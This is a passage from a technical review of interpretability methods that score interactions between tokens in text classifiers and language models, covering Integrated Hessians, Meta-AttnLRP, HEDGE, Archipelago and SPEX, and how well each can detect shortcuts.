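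The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests because it compares texts of different lengths. For texts of one fixed length, a transformer could give every token equal attention and average their contributions, which would be additive. So the proof does not rule out accurate token scores for a single review when the developer replaces words with mask tokens instead of deleting them. Whether the scores are accurate depends on what the network has learned.

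Leemann and colleagues propose replacing the single score with two numbers per token. A token's value $v$ is the output it would produce on its own. Its importance $s$ determines how much it counts when other tokens are present. Their model, SLALOM, combines them as

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose "great" has a value of 2 and "the" has a value of 0.4, and their importances give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The output for the two together is 1.84, whereas an additive model would give 2.4. In a real film review, Leemann and colleagues found that "the" had a positive value but such low importance that other words easily outweighed it.

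The test of SLALOM removed up to ten random tokens from texts and compared the predicted change in the output with the actual change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's. Fitting the version tested took about 4 seconds per text, roughly as long as LIME, while plain gradients took a hundredth of a second.

This makes SLALOM a better description of how tokens compete for attention, but not of the shortcuts that matter here. Its output is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest token values. If two words each produce 0 alone, SLALOM must give 0 for the pair, so it can't represent the "both needed" rule. It can't represent negation either. If "good" alone gives 1 and "not" alone gives 0, it can't give −1 for "not good". Swapping two words never changes its output. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the meaning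 of phrases or clauses.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) also finds that softmax causes problems for LRP, a method that passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer. When LRP bypassed the softmax step, the correlation between its scores and the effect of deleting single tokens rose from 0.22 to 0.52 on a sentiment dataset. But single deletions miss redundant cues, so closer agreement with them doesn't guarantee more faithful scores.

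### Finding the rule with more than one input

These limits apply to the scores for a single text, but a developer can compare scores across texts. In the two-word example, Integrated Gradients gives the first word ½ when both words are present. In a text with only that word, it gives ½ if the effects are separate, 0 if both words are needed, and 1 if either is enough, so comparing the two texts reveals the rule. Bastings and colleagues' decoys, which contain only one of the two planted tokens, would allow this comparison. In real reviews, a developer could compare the score of "3" in ratings with its score in phrases like "3 hours long".

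If the collection lacks suitable texts, the developer can make them by deleting words. To measure the interaction of one pair, the developer runs the classifier four times, with both words, with each word alone, and with neither. Testing every pair in a 200-token text would take 20,101 runs, but the developer can use the scores to narrow the search. Keeping or deleting each of the five highest-scoring tokens gives only 32 combinations, so the developer can test them all.

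*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that fits a linear model to the effects of random deletions and pushes most of the weights to zero. The method depends on the language model relying on only a small part of its input, which is often the case. It can then work with fewer deletions than there are pieces of text to score. The fitted model still adds up separate effects, so it can be used to find candidate words to test together, but not the rule that connects them.

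Camburu and colleagues suggest combining Shapley values with a minimal sufficient subset, a set of tokens that preserves the prediction on its own but fails to if any token is removed. In their example with "nice" and "very good", this subset is "very" and "good", the phrase that the Shapley ranking obscured. In the review with "good" and "nice", it is "nice" alone. The developer would learn that "nice" was sufficient and that "good" mattered only as a fallback.

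Sufficient subsets can also miss cues the model uses. When several subsets exist, many algorithms return only one, so the developer may not notice the redundant cue. Subsets can omit words whose effects cancel out, too. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, a beer review praises the appearance and smell but criticises the taste. The smell adds 0.6 and the taste subtracts 0.6, so "amazing" and "appearance" are sufficient for the final score, although the model used all three judgments.

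Guided deletions work best when both words rank near the top and the text still reads naturally without one of them. They can fail when cues are redundant, because words with gradients near zero don't make the shortlist. Integrated Gradients may find those words, but if three cues are each sufficient, the prediction won't change until the developer deletes all three at once.

Comparing texts also fails if two words always occur together in the data, because deleting one creates a text unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the output may change simply because the input is unfamiliar, so a drop in the output would not prove that the classifier had learned to require both words.

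Some combinations require an edit other than deletion. To test whether order matters, the developer has to swap the words, because deleting one also breaks up the pair. To test for overlap between two sentences, the developer has to reword them, as Ravuru and Srivastava did.

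## Scoring pairs of tokens

The second view keeps gradient attribution but gives combinations of tokens their own scores. The developer gets a table with a row and a column for every token, and each cell shows how strongly two tokens interact. A developer who tests for interactions by deleting words has to choose which words to try, but the table covers every pair in the text. It could therefore reveal that "but" and "still" interact even if neither ranks near the top on its own.

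Some shortcuts also fit a table of pair scores much better than a list of token scores. In the token-in-context shortcut that Bastings and colleagues planted, one token matters only when another is present, which a single cell can represent. Pair scores can also represent matches between two texts. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a model that checks a claim against evidence. Token scores might highlight "Rodney", "California" and "USA", while pair scores might link "Rodney" in the claim to "Rodney" in the evidence. If pair scores for a classifier's entailment predictions on MNLI showed strong links between identical words, a developer would have good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on word overlap.

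### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

Janizek and colleagues score pairs of tokens with Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first application scores token $i$. That score is a differentiable function of the whole input, so the second application can measure how much token $j$ contributed to it.

The "both needed" rule from the previous section, $f = ab$, shows how this works. With a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients score of the first word is $ab/2$, which is ½ when both words are present. The same method can then be applied to $ab/2$. Its derivative with respect to $b$ is $a/2$, which rises from 0 to ½ along the path and averages ¼, so the second word contributes ¼ to the first word's score of ½.

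For the "either is enough" rule, the first word's score is $a - ab/2$. Its derivative with respect to $b$ is $-a/2$, and the pair score is −¼. If the words have separate effects, the first word's score is $a/2$, which doesn't depend on $b$, so the pair score is 0.

The general formula, with $x'$ as the baseline, is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \int_0^1 \alpha\beta \, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j} \, d\alpha \, d\beta$$

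The fraction is a second derivative. The first derivative with respect to $x_i$ measures how sensitive the output is to token $i$, and the second derivative measures how that sensitivity changes when token $j$ changes slightly. The method is named after the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, so the score of a word pair is the sum over every combination of one entry from each embedding.

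Each token also has its own score, which is its Integrated Gradients score minus its pair scores. The cells add up to the output minus the baseline output, as in this table for the three rules.

| | Separate effects | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, each word | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Pair score, in each direction | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| Each word's own score | ½ | ¼ | ¾ |
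| Sum of all four cells | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pair scores distinguish three rules that have identical token scores.

Computing second derivatives only at the actual input is simpler, but saturation affects them as it does ordinary gradients. Janizek and colleagues' network, which responds when exactly one of two inputs is on, is flat around every example in its data, so the second derivatives there are zero. Integrated Hessians integrates second derivatives along the path and finds the negative interaction.

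### Networks with no second derivatives

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, $\max(0, z)$. A network made only of ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning its output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The second derivative is zero on every piece, so a method based on second derivatives finds no interactions. For example, such a network could implement "either is enough" as $\min(1, a+b)$. The two words are redundant, but the whole interaction is in the crease at $a + b = 1$, where the second derivative is undefined.

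Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus when they compute the scores:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The curve gets closer to ReLU as $\beta$ increases, and at $\beta = 10$ the two never differ by more than 0.07. In the example, a close approximation gives a pair score of about −0.17 instead of 0. The replacement requires no retraining, and Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that it hardly changes a network's outputs or its first-order scores. A smoother curve also reduces the number of points needed to approximate the integral. BERT and DistilBERT don't need the replacement because their activation function, GELU, is already smooth.

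### Sentences and simulated data

For their text experiment, Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT to classify sentences from film reviews, and it reached 91% accuracy. Besides "not bad", they discuss the phrase "painfully funny". "Painfully" had a negative score, but its interaction with "funny" was strongly positive.

They also tested phrases with several negative words. DistilBERT was 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" was negative and 99.84% confident about "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Each adjective had a negative interaction with "movie", but the adjectives had positive interactions with one another. Because the scores measure support for a positive label, these positive interactions reflect redundancy, as the other adjectives add little after "bad". Scores for individual tokens would show only that each adjective counts for less as more are added.

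These examples make sense, but nobody knows the right pair scores for a real sentence. Janizek and colleagues acknowledge that many other pairs were less intuitive. They suggest that the dataset may have been too small to teach the model sensible interactions, or that the model may have learned effects involving more than two words. Some of the scores may also have been wrong. The method used a baseline of zero vectors, which made Integrated Gradients less precise in some of Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT.

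Simulated data allow a stricter check because the true contribution of each pair is known. Janizek and colleagues trained small networks on functions of five random numbers and compared the pair scores for individual inputs with these true contributions. When the function was a weighted sum of products, the rank correlation was 0.99 for Integrated Hessians and 0.01 for second derivatives at the input. When the function used the larger or smaller number of each pair instead of the product, the correlation for Integrated Hessians fell to 0.31, which was still the highest of the methods tested.

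The second result matters more for shortcuts because, when inputs can only be 0 or 1, the smaller of two numbers represents "both are needed" and the larger represents "either is enough". However, part of the low correlation may come from the answer key, which includes the separate effects of each number in the interaction when scoring the larger of the two.

### Attributing one token's score to another

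The table for the three rules also shows a weakness of Integrated Hessians. Under "both needed", neither word has any effect alone, yet each gets an individual score of ¼. The two pair scores add up to ½, while the interaction as defined earlier is 1. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* calls this leakage and explains that it happens because both inputs vary together along the path.

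The paper's alternative keeps one token in place. To explain the score of token $i$, the method hides all the other tokens and then puts them back one at a time. When token $j$ returns, the method records the change in the score of token $i$. The average change over all possible orders is the influence of $j$ on $i$:

$$\varphi_{j \to i} = \text{average of } \big[\, s_i(S \cup \{i, j\}) - s_i(S \cup \{i\}) \,\big]$$

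Here $S$ is the set of tokens restored before $j$, and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ when only the tokens in brackets are visible. The score of token $i$ when all other tokens are hidden is treated as that token's own effect.

With Integrated Gradients as the underlying score, the first word in the "both needed" case scores ½ when the second word is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The influence is therefore ½ in each direction, and neither word has an effect on its own. In the "either is enough" case, the first word scores ½ when the second is visible and 1 when it is hidden, so the influence is −½ in each direction. The two directions add up to the full interaction, which is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. A developer could compare a text with both words to a text with one of them by hand, and this method extends that comparison to every pair.

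Two tokens can influence each other differently. In a radiology report with the phrase "pulmonary embolism", the presence of "embolism" increased the weight a language model gave to "pulmonary", but the presence of "pulmonary" reduced the weight it gave to "embolism". Integrated Hessians gives the same score in both directions, so it can't represent this difference.

The method works with any token score that a developer can recompute on partly hidden text, so in principle it could use Grad-L2, which performed best for BERT in Bastings and colleagues' tests. For language models, the paper uses AttnLRP, a version of LRP with special rules for attention, and calls the combination Meta-AttnLRP.

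### The test on Gemma models

The researchers tried Meta-AttnLRP on eight open language models from Google's Gemma 3 family. The models came in four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each with and without training to follow instructions. The researchers chose 21 prompts and marked two to four pairs of interacting tokens in each, such as "not" and "bad". The models wrote answers of up to 100 tokens, and the researchers averaged the scores over all the tokens in each answer.

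They then ranked the pairs in each prompt and measured recall, the share of the marked pairs that appeared near the top (at most the top 15%). Meta-AttnLRP scored each pair by the larger of its two influences in absolute value. The baseline used only token scores, taking the absolute value of the sum of the two tokens' AttnLRP scores, $|s_i + s_j|$.

Suppose "not" scores −2 and "bad" scores 2. The sum is 0, so the baseline puts this pair at the bottom, even though both tokens are influential. The researchers chose this formula because they consider such cancellation the case where token scores fail. But a developer who dropped the signs before adding would get 4 and put the pair near the top. Grad-L2 scores are never negative, so they can't cancel. An advantage over this baseline could therefore come partly from how the baseline adds the scores.

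The paper plots recall as curves and reports no significant differences between model sizes. Models without instruction training gave different results, which the researchers attribute to those models not understanding some of the prompts. They describe the experiment as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say that a rigorous comparison would also have to measure faithfulness. The marked pairs are those people expect to matter, so recall measures how plausible the scores are. This is a serious limitation for finding shortcuts, because a shortcut may depend on a pair that nobody would think to mark.

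The same framework has better evidence from models that match text to images. The researchers arranged four pictures in a grid and measured how much of the total interaction linked each object's name to the right picture. For CLIP, a widely used model, three ordinary attribution methods scored 25%, which is no better than chance. The pair versions of those methods scored 84% to 90%. This suggests the approach can identify the right pairs when the answer is fairly clear, but matching words to pictures is quite different from finding two words that jointly determine a label.

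### Second derivatives in a single token score

Using second derivatives does not by itself produce pair scores. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use them in a method for decoder-only language models that still returns one score per token:

$$s_i = M_i \, (\beta H_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ estimates how much information attention carries from token $i$ to the position of the predicted token. $I_i$ measures how much hiding token $i$ changes the predicted probabilities, and $H_i$ is based on second derivatives. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

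Pramanik and colleagues describe $H_i$ as capturing interactions between tokens. But computing every second derivative is infeasible, since even BERT would have about 24 billion of them for a 200-token text. They therefore estimate $H_i$ by nudging the embedding of token $i$ and measuring how the gradient at token $i$ changes, which leaves out second derivatives that involve two different tokens. Under the "both needed" rule, $H_i$ would be zero for both words, because the output changes linearly when only one word changes. Including the omitted derivatives still wouldn't distinguish "both needed" from "either is enough", because HETA ignores the signs of second derivatives and would give each word an $H_i$ of 1 under both rules.

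Pramanik and colleagues also argue that second derivatives help where gradients vanish, and give the example of a ReLU in its flat region. But the ReLU's second derivative is also zero in that region, so it would not help there.

HETA may still score tokens better than other methods do. In one test, 2,000 texts each combined an irrelevant story with a science passage that contained the answer to a question. In all four models tested, HETA concentrated its scores on the relevant evidence more than any of the nine other methods did. On Llama-3.1, HETA scored 5.10 on this measure, the next best method scored 3.78, and Integrated Gradients scored slightly below zero. These figures are hard to interpret because HETA's token scores are never negative and, according to the paper, add up to 1 for each text, so the measure as defined could not exceed 1.

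Another experiment varied the weights given to the second derivatives and to the effect of hiding tokens. The faithfulness error was 0.254 with second derivatives alone, 0.179 with the effect of hiding tokens alone, and 0.108 with equal weights. So the second derivatives seem to add useful information, but a developer would still get a list of tokens that doesn't show which ones belong together.

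### Tests with a known rule

None of these three papers tests its method on a planted shortcut. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) comes closest, using an LSTM trained on an artificial language. In every valid string, the first two symbols were identical and the rest were random. Only the interaction between those two symbols mattered, so a good method should rank that pair first.

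With a baseline of zeros, every method that needed a baseline made some mistakes. Plain second derivatives at the input, which need no baseline, did better than all of them. When the researchers sampled baselines instead, several methods ranked the right pair first for every string. This is encouraging, especially since the rule, a match between two tokens, is like a very small version of word overlap. The difference between the two baselines also suggests that pair scores are sensitive to the choice of baseline, as Bastings and colleagues found for Integrated Gradients. Plain second derivatives did much worse in Janizek and colleagues' simulations, so it isn't clear which pair method a developer should prefer.

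An LSTM that has learned only one rule is also a much easier case than BERT, which has learned the shortcut along with everything else. A direct test would repeat Bastings and colleagues' token-in-context experiment and check whether the two planted tokens form the highest-scoring pair. It would also check that the pair score disappears, as it should, on the decoys, which contain only one of the tokens. The sentences in SST-2 are short, so the computation would probably be feasible.

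### Cost and readability

Longer texts are a problem because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. With Integrated Hessians, one second-derivative pass can fill in one row of the table at one point on the path. Janizek and colleagues used 256 points for their sentences. At that setting, a 200-token review would take 51,200 passes, compared with 256 for Integrated Gradients. Each pass also takes longer on a longer text, so doubling the length at least quadruples the work.

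Janizek and colleagues found that their method was slower than the alternatives on small inputs but scaled better, because the alternatives had to run the network at least once per pair. They estimated that a sampling version of Shapley interactions would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, even for a simple five-layer network.

Meta-AttnLRP samples 32 combinations of hidden tokens for each token other than the one it explains, rather than trying every combination. For a 200-token review, that means at least 6,368 partly hidden copies, and more if each token's score needs its own sample. HETA needs much less computation because it doesn't score pairs. Its full version took 1,230 seconds for 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens each.

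Scoring only pairs of tokens that already rank high individually would save time, but it would lose the main advantage of a full table and could miss redundant words, as guided deletions can.

Even a complete and correct table can be hard to use. Sun notes that isolated pairs of tokens may lack semantic coherence. One of the two pairs the researchers highlighted in the radiology prompt was "class" and "ify", the two pieces of "classify". This interaction may be real, since neither piece means much without the other, but it doesn't help a developer find shortcuts. Averaging over a corpus is also harder with pairs, because BERT's vocabulary allows about 450 million, and most would occur too rarely for a reliable average.

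Pair scores don't show the order of the tokens either. With the ordered-pair shortcut, a developer who saw a high score for "zeroa" and "onea" would still have to swap the two tokens to find the rule.

The rating "3 out of 10" has four tokens and six pairs. If a classifier outputs 1 only when all four tokens are present, Integrated Hessians with a baseline of zero gives every pair a score of 1/16 in each direction, and every token 1/16 of its own. A second classifier that added ¼ for each pair present and subtracted ⅛ for each token present would also output 1 for the full phrase, and Integrated Hessians would give it the same scores. But if one token were missing, the first classifier would output 0 and the second ⅜. Pair scores therefore can't show whether a classifier needs the whole phrase or responds to overlapping pairs within it, just as token scores can't show whether it needs two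 words together or responds to each separately.

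## Scoring phrases and larger sets of tokens

Pair scores can't show whether a classifier needs all four tokens of "3 out of 10". The next step is to score sets of four, but a 200-token review has about 65 million of them, so methods that go beyond pairs have to narrow the search. Some score only phrases or other groups that an algorithm or a person has picked out. Others consider sets of any tokens but assume that only a few sets matter.

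### Separating a phrase from its context

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which scores phrases in an LSTM. For a phrase that the developer chooses, the method splits the LSTM's state, the vector that carries information from word to word, into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The first part, $\beta_t$, comes from the phrase alone. The second, $\gamma_t$, contains everything else, including interactions between the phrase and its context. These interactions arise when the LSTM multiplies vectors. When it multiplies $\beta + \gamma$ by $\beta' + \gamma'$, the method assigns only the product $\beta\beta'$ to the phrase. The LSTM also applies activation functions such as tanh, and the method splits their output between $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by averaging over the orders in which the inputs could be added, as Shapley values do.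 After the last word, the method applies the classifier's weights to $\beta$ to get the phrase's score.

The interaction is the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts. Under the "both needed" rule, $f = ab$, each word scores 0 on its own because the product $ab$ also involves the other word, which is then part of the context. The phrase containing both words scores 1, so the method gives the correct interaction of 1.

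In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "used to be" as strongly negative and "my favorite" as strongly positive. Other methods, including Integrated Gradients, scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Murdoch and colleagues then searched film reviews for long phrases whose sentiment was the opposite of the whole review's. They measured how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition got 0.74, gradient times input 0.61 and Integrated Gradients 0.33.

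People had labelled the sentiment of these phrases, so the test shows that the scores match human judgment, which may differ from how the LSTM used the phrases. The methods also measure different things. The sum of a phrase's Integrated Gradients scores estimates what the phrase contributed in this review, where "favorite" may have counted against the product. Contextual decomposition estimates what the phrase contributes without its context.

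The equations apply only to LSTMs, and *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that they are approximate, because words interact nonlinearly. Integrated Directional Gradients, which Sikdar and colleagues introduced in 2021, doesn't depend on the LSTM's structure. It follows a path from a baseline to the real input and measures how fast the output changes when all the embeddings in a phrase move together. Sikdar and colleagues found that it detected negations and conjunctions in sentiment classifiers. Sun groups it with Integrated Hessians as a gradient-based method for interactions.

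But the effect of a small joint movement is the sum of the effects of moving each word separately, so the method can't distinguish the three two-word rules any better than summed Integrated Gradients scores can.

### Splitting a text at its weakest links

A developer looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't know which phrases to score. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, a method that chooses the phrases based on the classifier's behaviour. HEDGE starts with the whole text and cuts it where the words on either side interact least. It then cuts at the weakest interaction within any of the resulting pieces, and continues until only single words remain. The result is a tree in which phrases whose words interact strongly stay whole the longest.

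HEDGE measures the interaction between two pieces of text by comparing the classifier's output with both visible, with either one hidden, and with both hidden, replacing hidden words with a padding token. It averages this comparison over different choices of which other pieces to hide. There are too many choices to try them all, so it varies only the neighbouring pieces, assuming that words interact most with those near them. Each phrase's score is the classifier's output for the predicted label when only that phrase is visible, minus its output for the strongest other label.

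In one positive review, HEDGE grouped "not a bad" together for BERT, which labelled the review correctly. For an LSTM that labelled it incorrectly, HEDGE's tree did not group those words, and "bad" pushed the prediction toward negative.

Chen and colleagues also moved the words of each text's top phrase to random positions. The probability BERT gave its original label fell by an average of 12 percentage points on SST-2 and 10 on IMDB, compared with 2 and 5 for the LSTM. This is one of the few tests here that could detect a shortcut based on adjacency or order, since hiding words leaves the rest in the same order. But they don't report what happens when they scatter a random phrase of the same length, so some of the drop may come from garbling the text.

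Chen and colleagues also showed crowd workers the top phrase, cut to at most five words, and asked them to guess the model's prediction. For the LSTM, workers guessed correctly on 89% of reviews with HEDGE and 85% with LIME. For BERT with HEDGE, the figure was only 75%, which Chen and colleagues suggest may reflect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A low figure isn't necessarily bad for debugging, because people may be unable to guess a label from a shortcut.

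HEDGE's phrases are always unbroken runs of words, so if a shortcut consists of two words 50 tokens apart, any phrase that contains both also contains everything between them. *PE* (2024) makes this criticism and describes a later method by Ju and colleagues that removes the restriction but is slow.

### Joining pairs into sets

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) avoids the restriction with a framework called Archipelago. It tests every pair of tokens with the same four-way comparison, once with all the other tokens in place and once with them replaced by underscores, then averages the squares of the two results. Next, it joins interacting pairs that share a token, so if "3" interacts with "out" and "out" with "10", the three form a set. If a classifier needs every token of "3 out of 10", each pair interacts while the other two tokens are in place, so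 the method can find the full phrase without testing sets of four.

The score of a set $I$ is the change in the output when its tokens replace the underscores in an otherwise blank text:

$$\phi(I) = f(x_I + b_{\setminus I}) - f(b)$$

Here $x_I$ stands for the tokens in the set, $b$ for the blank text, and $b_{\setminus I}$ for the blanks in all other positions.

Archipelago detects interacting tokens and scores them in separate steps, which addresses a practical problem with pair scores. Tsang and colleagues find it confusing that Integrated Hessians gave positive scores to pairs of redundant insults. Archipelago uses the redundancy only to find the set of insults, then gives the set a negative score.

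One test on SST compared phrase scores for BERT with human sentiment labels, using only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores. The correlation was 0.836 for Archipelago, 0.737 for summed Integrated Gradients and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. The low correlation for Integrated Hessians is weak evidence about whether the method is faithful, because there is no reason to expect a measure of redundancy to match sentiment. As with contextual decomposition, the test measures how well the scores agree with human judgments.

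Unlike the pair scores, Archipelago's output does not show whether both words are needed or either is enough. Squaring removes the sign of the interaction, so both cases produce the same set with the same score of 1. To tell them apart, a developer would have to score each word alone, which gives 0 if both are needed and 1 if either is enough.

Joining pairs that share a token could also link most of the words in a long text into one set if the text has many weak interactions. Tsang and colleagues kept only the three strongest pairs in their sentences, and *H-Sets* (2026), which compares against Archipelago on image classifiers, fixed the number of sets at five. A developer has to choose such a limit without knowing how large the shortcut is. Testing every pair in a 200-token review also takes about 40,200 runs of the classifier.

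### Linking spans between two texts

For tasks with two input texts, the useful unit may be a pair of phrases, one from each text. Sun describes a method by Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023) that treats tokens as points in a network and their interaction scores as the links. The Louvain algorithm then groups tokens that have stronger links to one another than to the rest, and the method uses these groups to pick out pairs of spans. In Sun's fact-checking example, it might link "the most populous county in the USA" in one text to "Los Angeles County" in the other. Phrase pairs could also make word overlap easier to recognise than a table of token pairs does.

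Sun compared token scores, token pairs and span pairs, and found that span pairs did best on most measures. However, agreement with human annotations traded off against comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted text is removed. Comprehensiveness usually matters more for finding shortcuts.

### Groups chosen by the user

Users can also group the words themselves with *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The tool removes different combinations of groups, records the model's answers, and estimates a Shapley value for each group. To check these values, it removes the groups from the highest score to the lowest and plots how quickly the answer changes. It also plots the change as it adds groups to an empty text. The areas under these curves give a fidelity score.

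In one example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that served only steak tartare to a customer who didn't eat raw meat. Scoring whole sentences identified the two relevant ones, with a fidelity of 0.77. When the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", fidelity rose to 0.96, and the scores showed that the model had used the decisive details.

Boyle and colleagues had ten people create explanations for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. Four machine learning experts then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, and chose the most helpful of each set of three. MExGen starts with large blocks of text and subdivides the highest-scoring one. The experts chose the explanation with human groupings 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

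With four judges and ten comparisons each, the percentages are uncertain, and Boyle and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. The judges rated helpfulness and were not asked to find flaws in a model. The study supports letting people adjust the groups when they want a readable explanation, but it doesn't show that people choose groups that reveal shortcuts they don't already suspect.

A group's score also applies only to the group as a whole. If "3 out of 10" is one group, a high score can't show whether "3" alone would have been enough. To find out, the user would need to split the group and compare the results.

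### Treating the output as a function of the mask

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) instead finds the sets from the data. The method hides different parts of an input and searches for a short formula that predicts the model's output from what remains visible. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models whose weights are secret.

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, with 1 for each visible word and 0 for each hidden one. For "Her acting never fails to impress", the mask 110111 hides "never", and a sentiment classifier's output switches from positive to negative. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ masks, and the classifier's output is a function of the mask, $f(m)$. Any such function can be written exactly as a Fourier transform:

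$$f(m) = \sum_{S} (-1)^{\text{number of visible words in } S} \, F(S)$$

The sum runs over every set of words $S$, and $F(S)$ is the coefficient of that set. $F(S)$ is added when an even number of the words in $S$ are visible and subtracted when an odd number are. The coefficients for the three two-word rules are as follows.

| | Separate effects | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
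| Coefficient of each word | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| Coefficient of the pair | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |

The single-word coefficients are identical, as the Integrated Gradients scores were, but the pair's coefficient distinguishes the rules. Coefficients for larger sets can also distinguish classifiers. The coefficient for the set of all four tokens in a rating is 1/16 if a classifier needs all four, and 0 if it only adds up the effects of single tokens and pairs. Integrated Hessians could not distinguish these two classifiers.

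### Finding the few large coefficients

A 200-word text has $2^{200}$ coefficients, so nobody can compute them all. Kang and colleagues assume that nearly all of them are close to zero and that the large ones involve few words, usually fewer than five. They cite earlier theory and experiments for this. If it holds, SPEX can find the large coefficients in four steps:

1. It runs the model on 256 masks with a particular mathematical structure. A small Fourier transform of the outputs sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and gives the sum in each bin. If large coefficients are rare, many bins contain only one.
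2. To find out which set a large coefficient belongs to, it repeats the runs after flipping a chosen group of words in every mask, so that visible words become hidden and hidden ones visible. This reverses the coefficient's sign if its set shares an odd number of words with the group. The pattern of signs over many flips identifies the set.
3. Small coefficients in the same bin add noise and can corrupt some of the signs. SPEX therefore chooses the flips according to an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications for recovering a message from a noisy signal.
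4. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other bins that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, so the search continues until nothing new turns up.

SPEX sorts the coefficients into bins in three ways. For a 200-word text, each sort uses 256 masks, and each mask has 41 versions (the original and 40 flips), so SPEX runs the model 31,488 times.

Earlier methods that list every possible interaction could handle about 20 inputs, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier by predicting the classifier's output for 10,000 new random masks of each review. The table gives the share of the output's variation that each method predicted, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows the best method that lists all sets up to a fixed size.

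| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | Listing all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | not feasible |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | not feasible |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |

SPEX was better than single-word scores at every length, by 0.12 to 0.26. But LIME's scores predicted more than half of the variation, which fits the earlier evidence that sentiment classifiers often come close to adding up separate words. The gap varied in question answering, and on DROP, a test that requires counting or arithmetic, it was only 0.05 for passages of 256 to 511 words.

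The average over random masks may also be the wrong measure for finding shortcuts. A random mask leaves all four tokens of a rating visible only one time in 16. A method could therefore miss a four-token shortcut entirely and still predict most outputs well, even if that shortcut determines the label of the full review.

### Supporting sentences and a trolley puzzle

HotpotQA is a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Each question requires combining facts from several sentences, and people have marked those sentences, so researchers can check interactions against known evidence. Kang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on HotpotQA, hiding whole sentences instead of words. Among the ten strongest interactions, SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than the other interaction methods, and it needed far fewer masks. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way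 interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

This shows that SPEX can find a meaningful set of three in a long input. However, the marks show what a person would need to answer the question, which may not be what the model used.

In an experiment closer to debugging, Kang and colleagues changed the well-known trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, which leaves no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values for single words attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model had matched the prompt to the original problem and answered that instead.

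They didn't confirm this by rewording the four terms, but they made a related edit for Llama-3.2-3B. SPEX found an interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet" in an irrelevant final sentence about not having stretched, and removing that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. The sentence evidently contributed to the errors, but most of them had another cause.

### Fewer runs with decision trees

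Tens of thousands of runs per input are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number by using another regularity. When a set of words has a large coefficient, the smaller sets made by leaving out one word usually do too. In samples from a sentiment task and an image captioning task, this held for more than 80% of the smaller sets on average.

Decision trees suit this pattern because they build combinations one word at a time. A tree might first check whether "never" is visible and, if it is, check whether "fails" is too. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits its outputs with gradient boosted trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients without running the model again and keeps the largest ones. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve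 the trees' accuracy.

For an input with 100 parts, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs. ProxySPEX matched its accuracy with about a tenth as many. Fitting the trees takes time, so total time fell by less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP. With the same limited number of runs, ProxySPEX predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear model of single words. SPEX was competitive with the linear model only when it had many runs.

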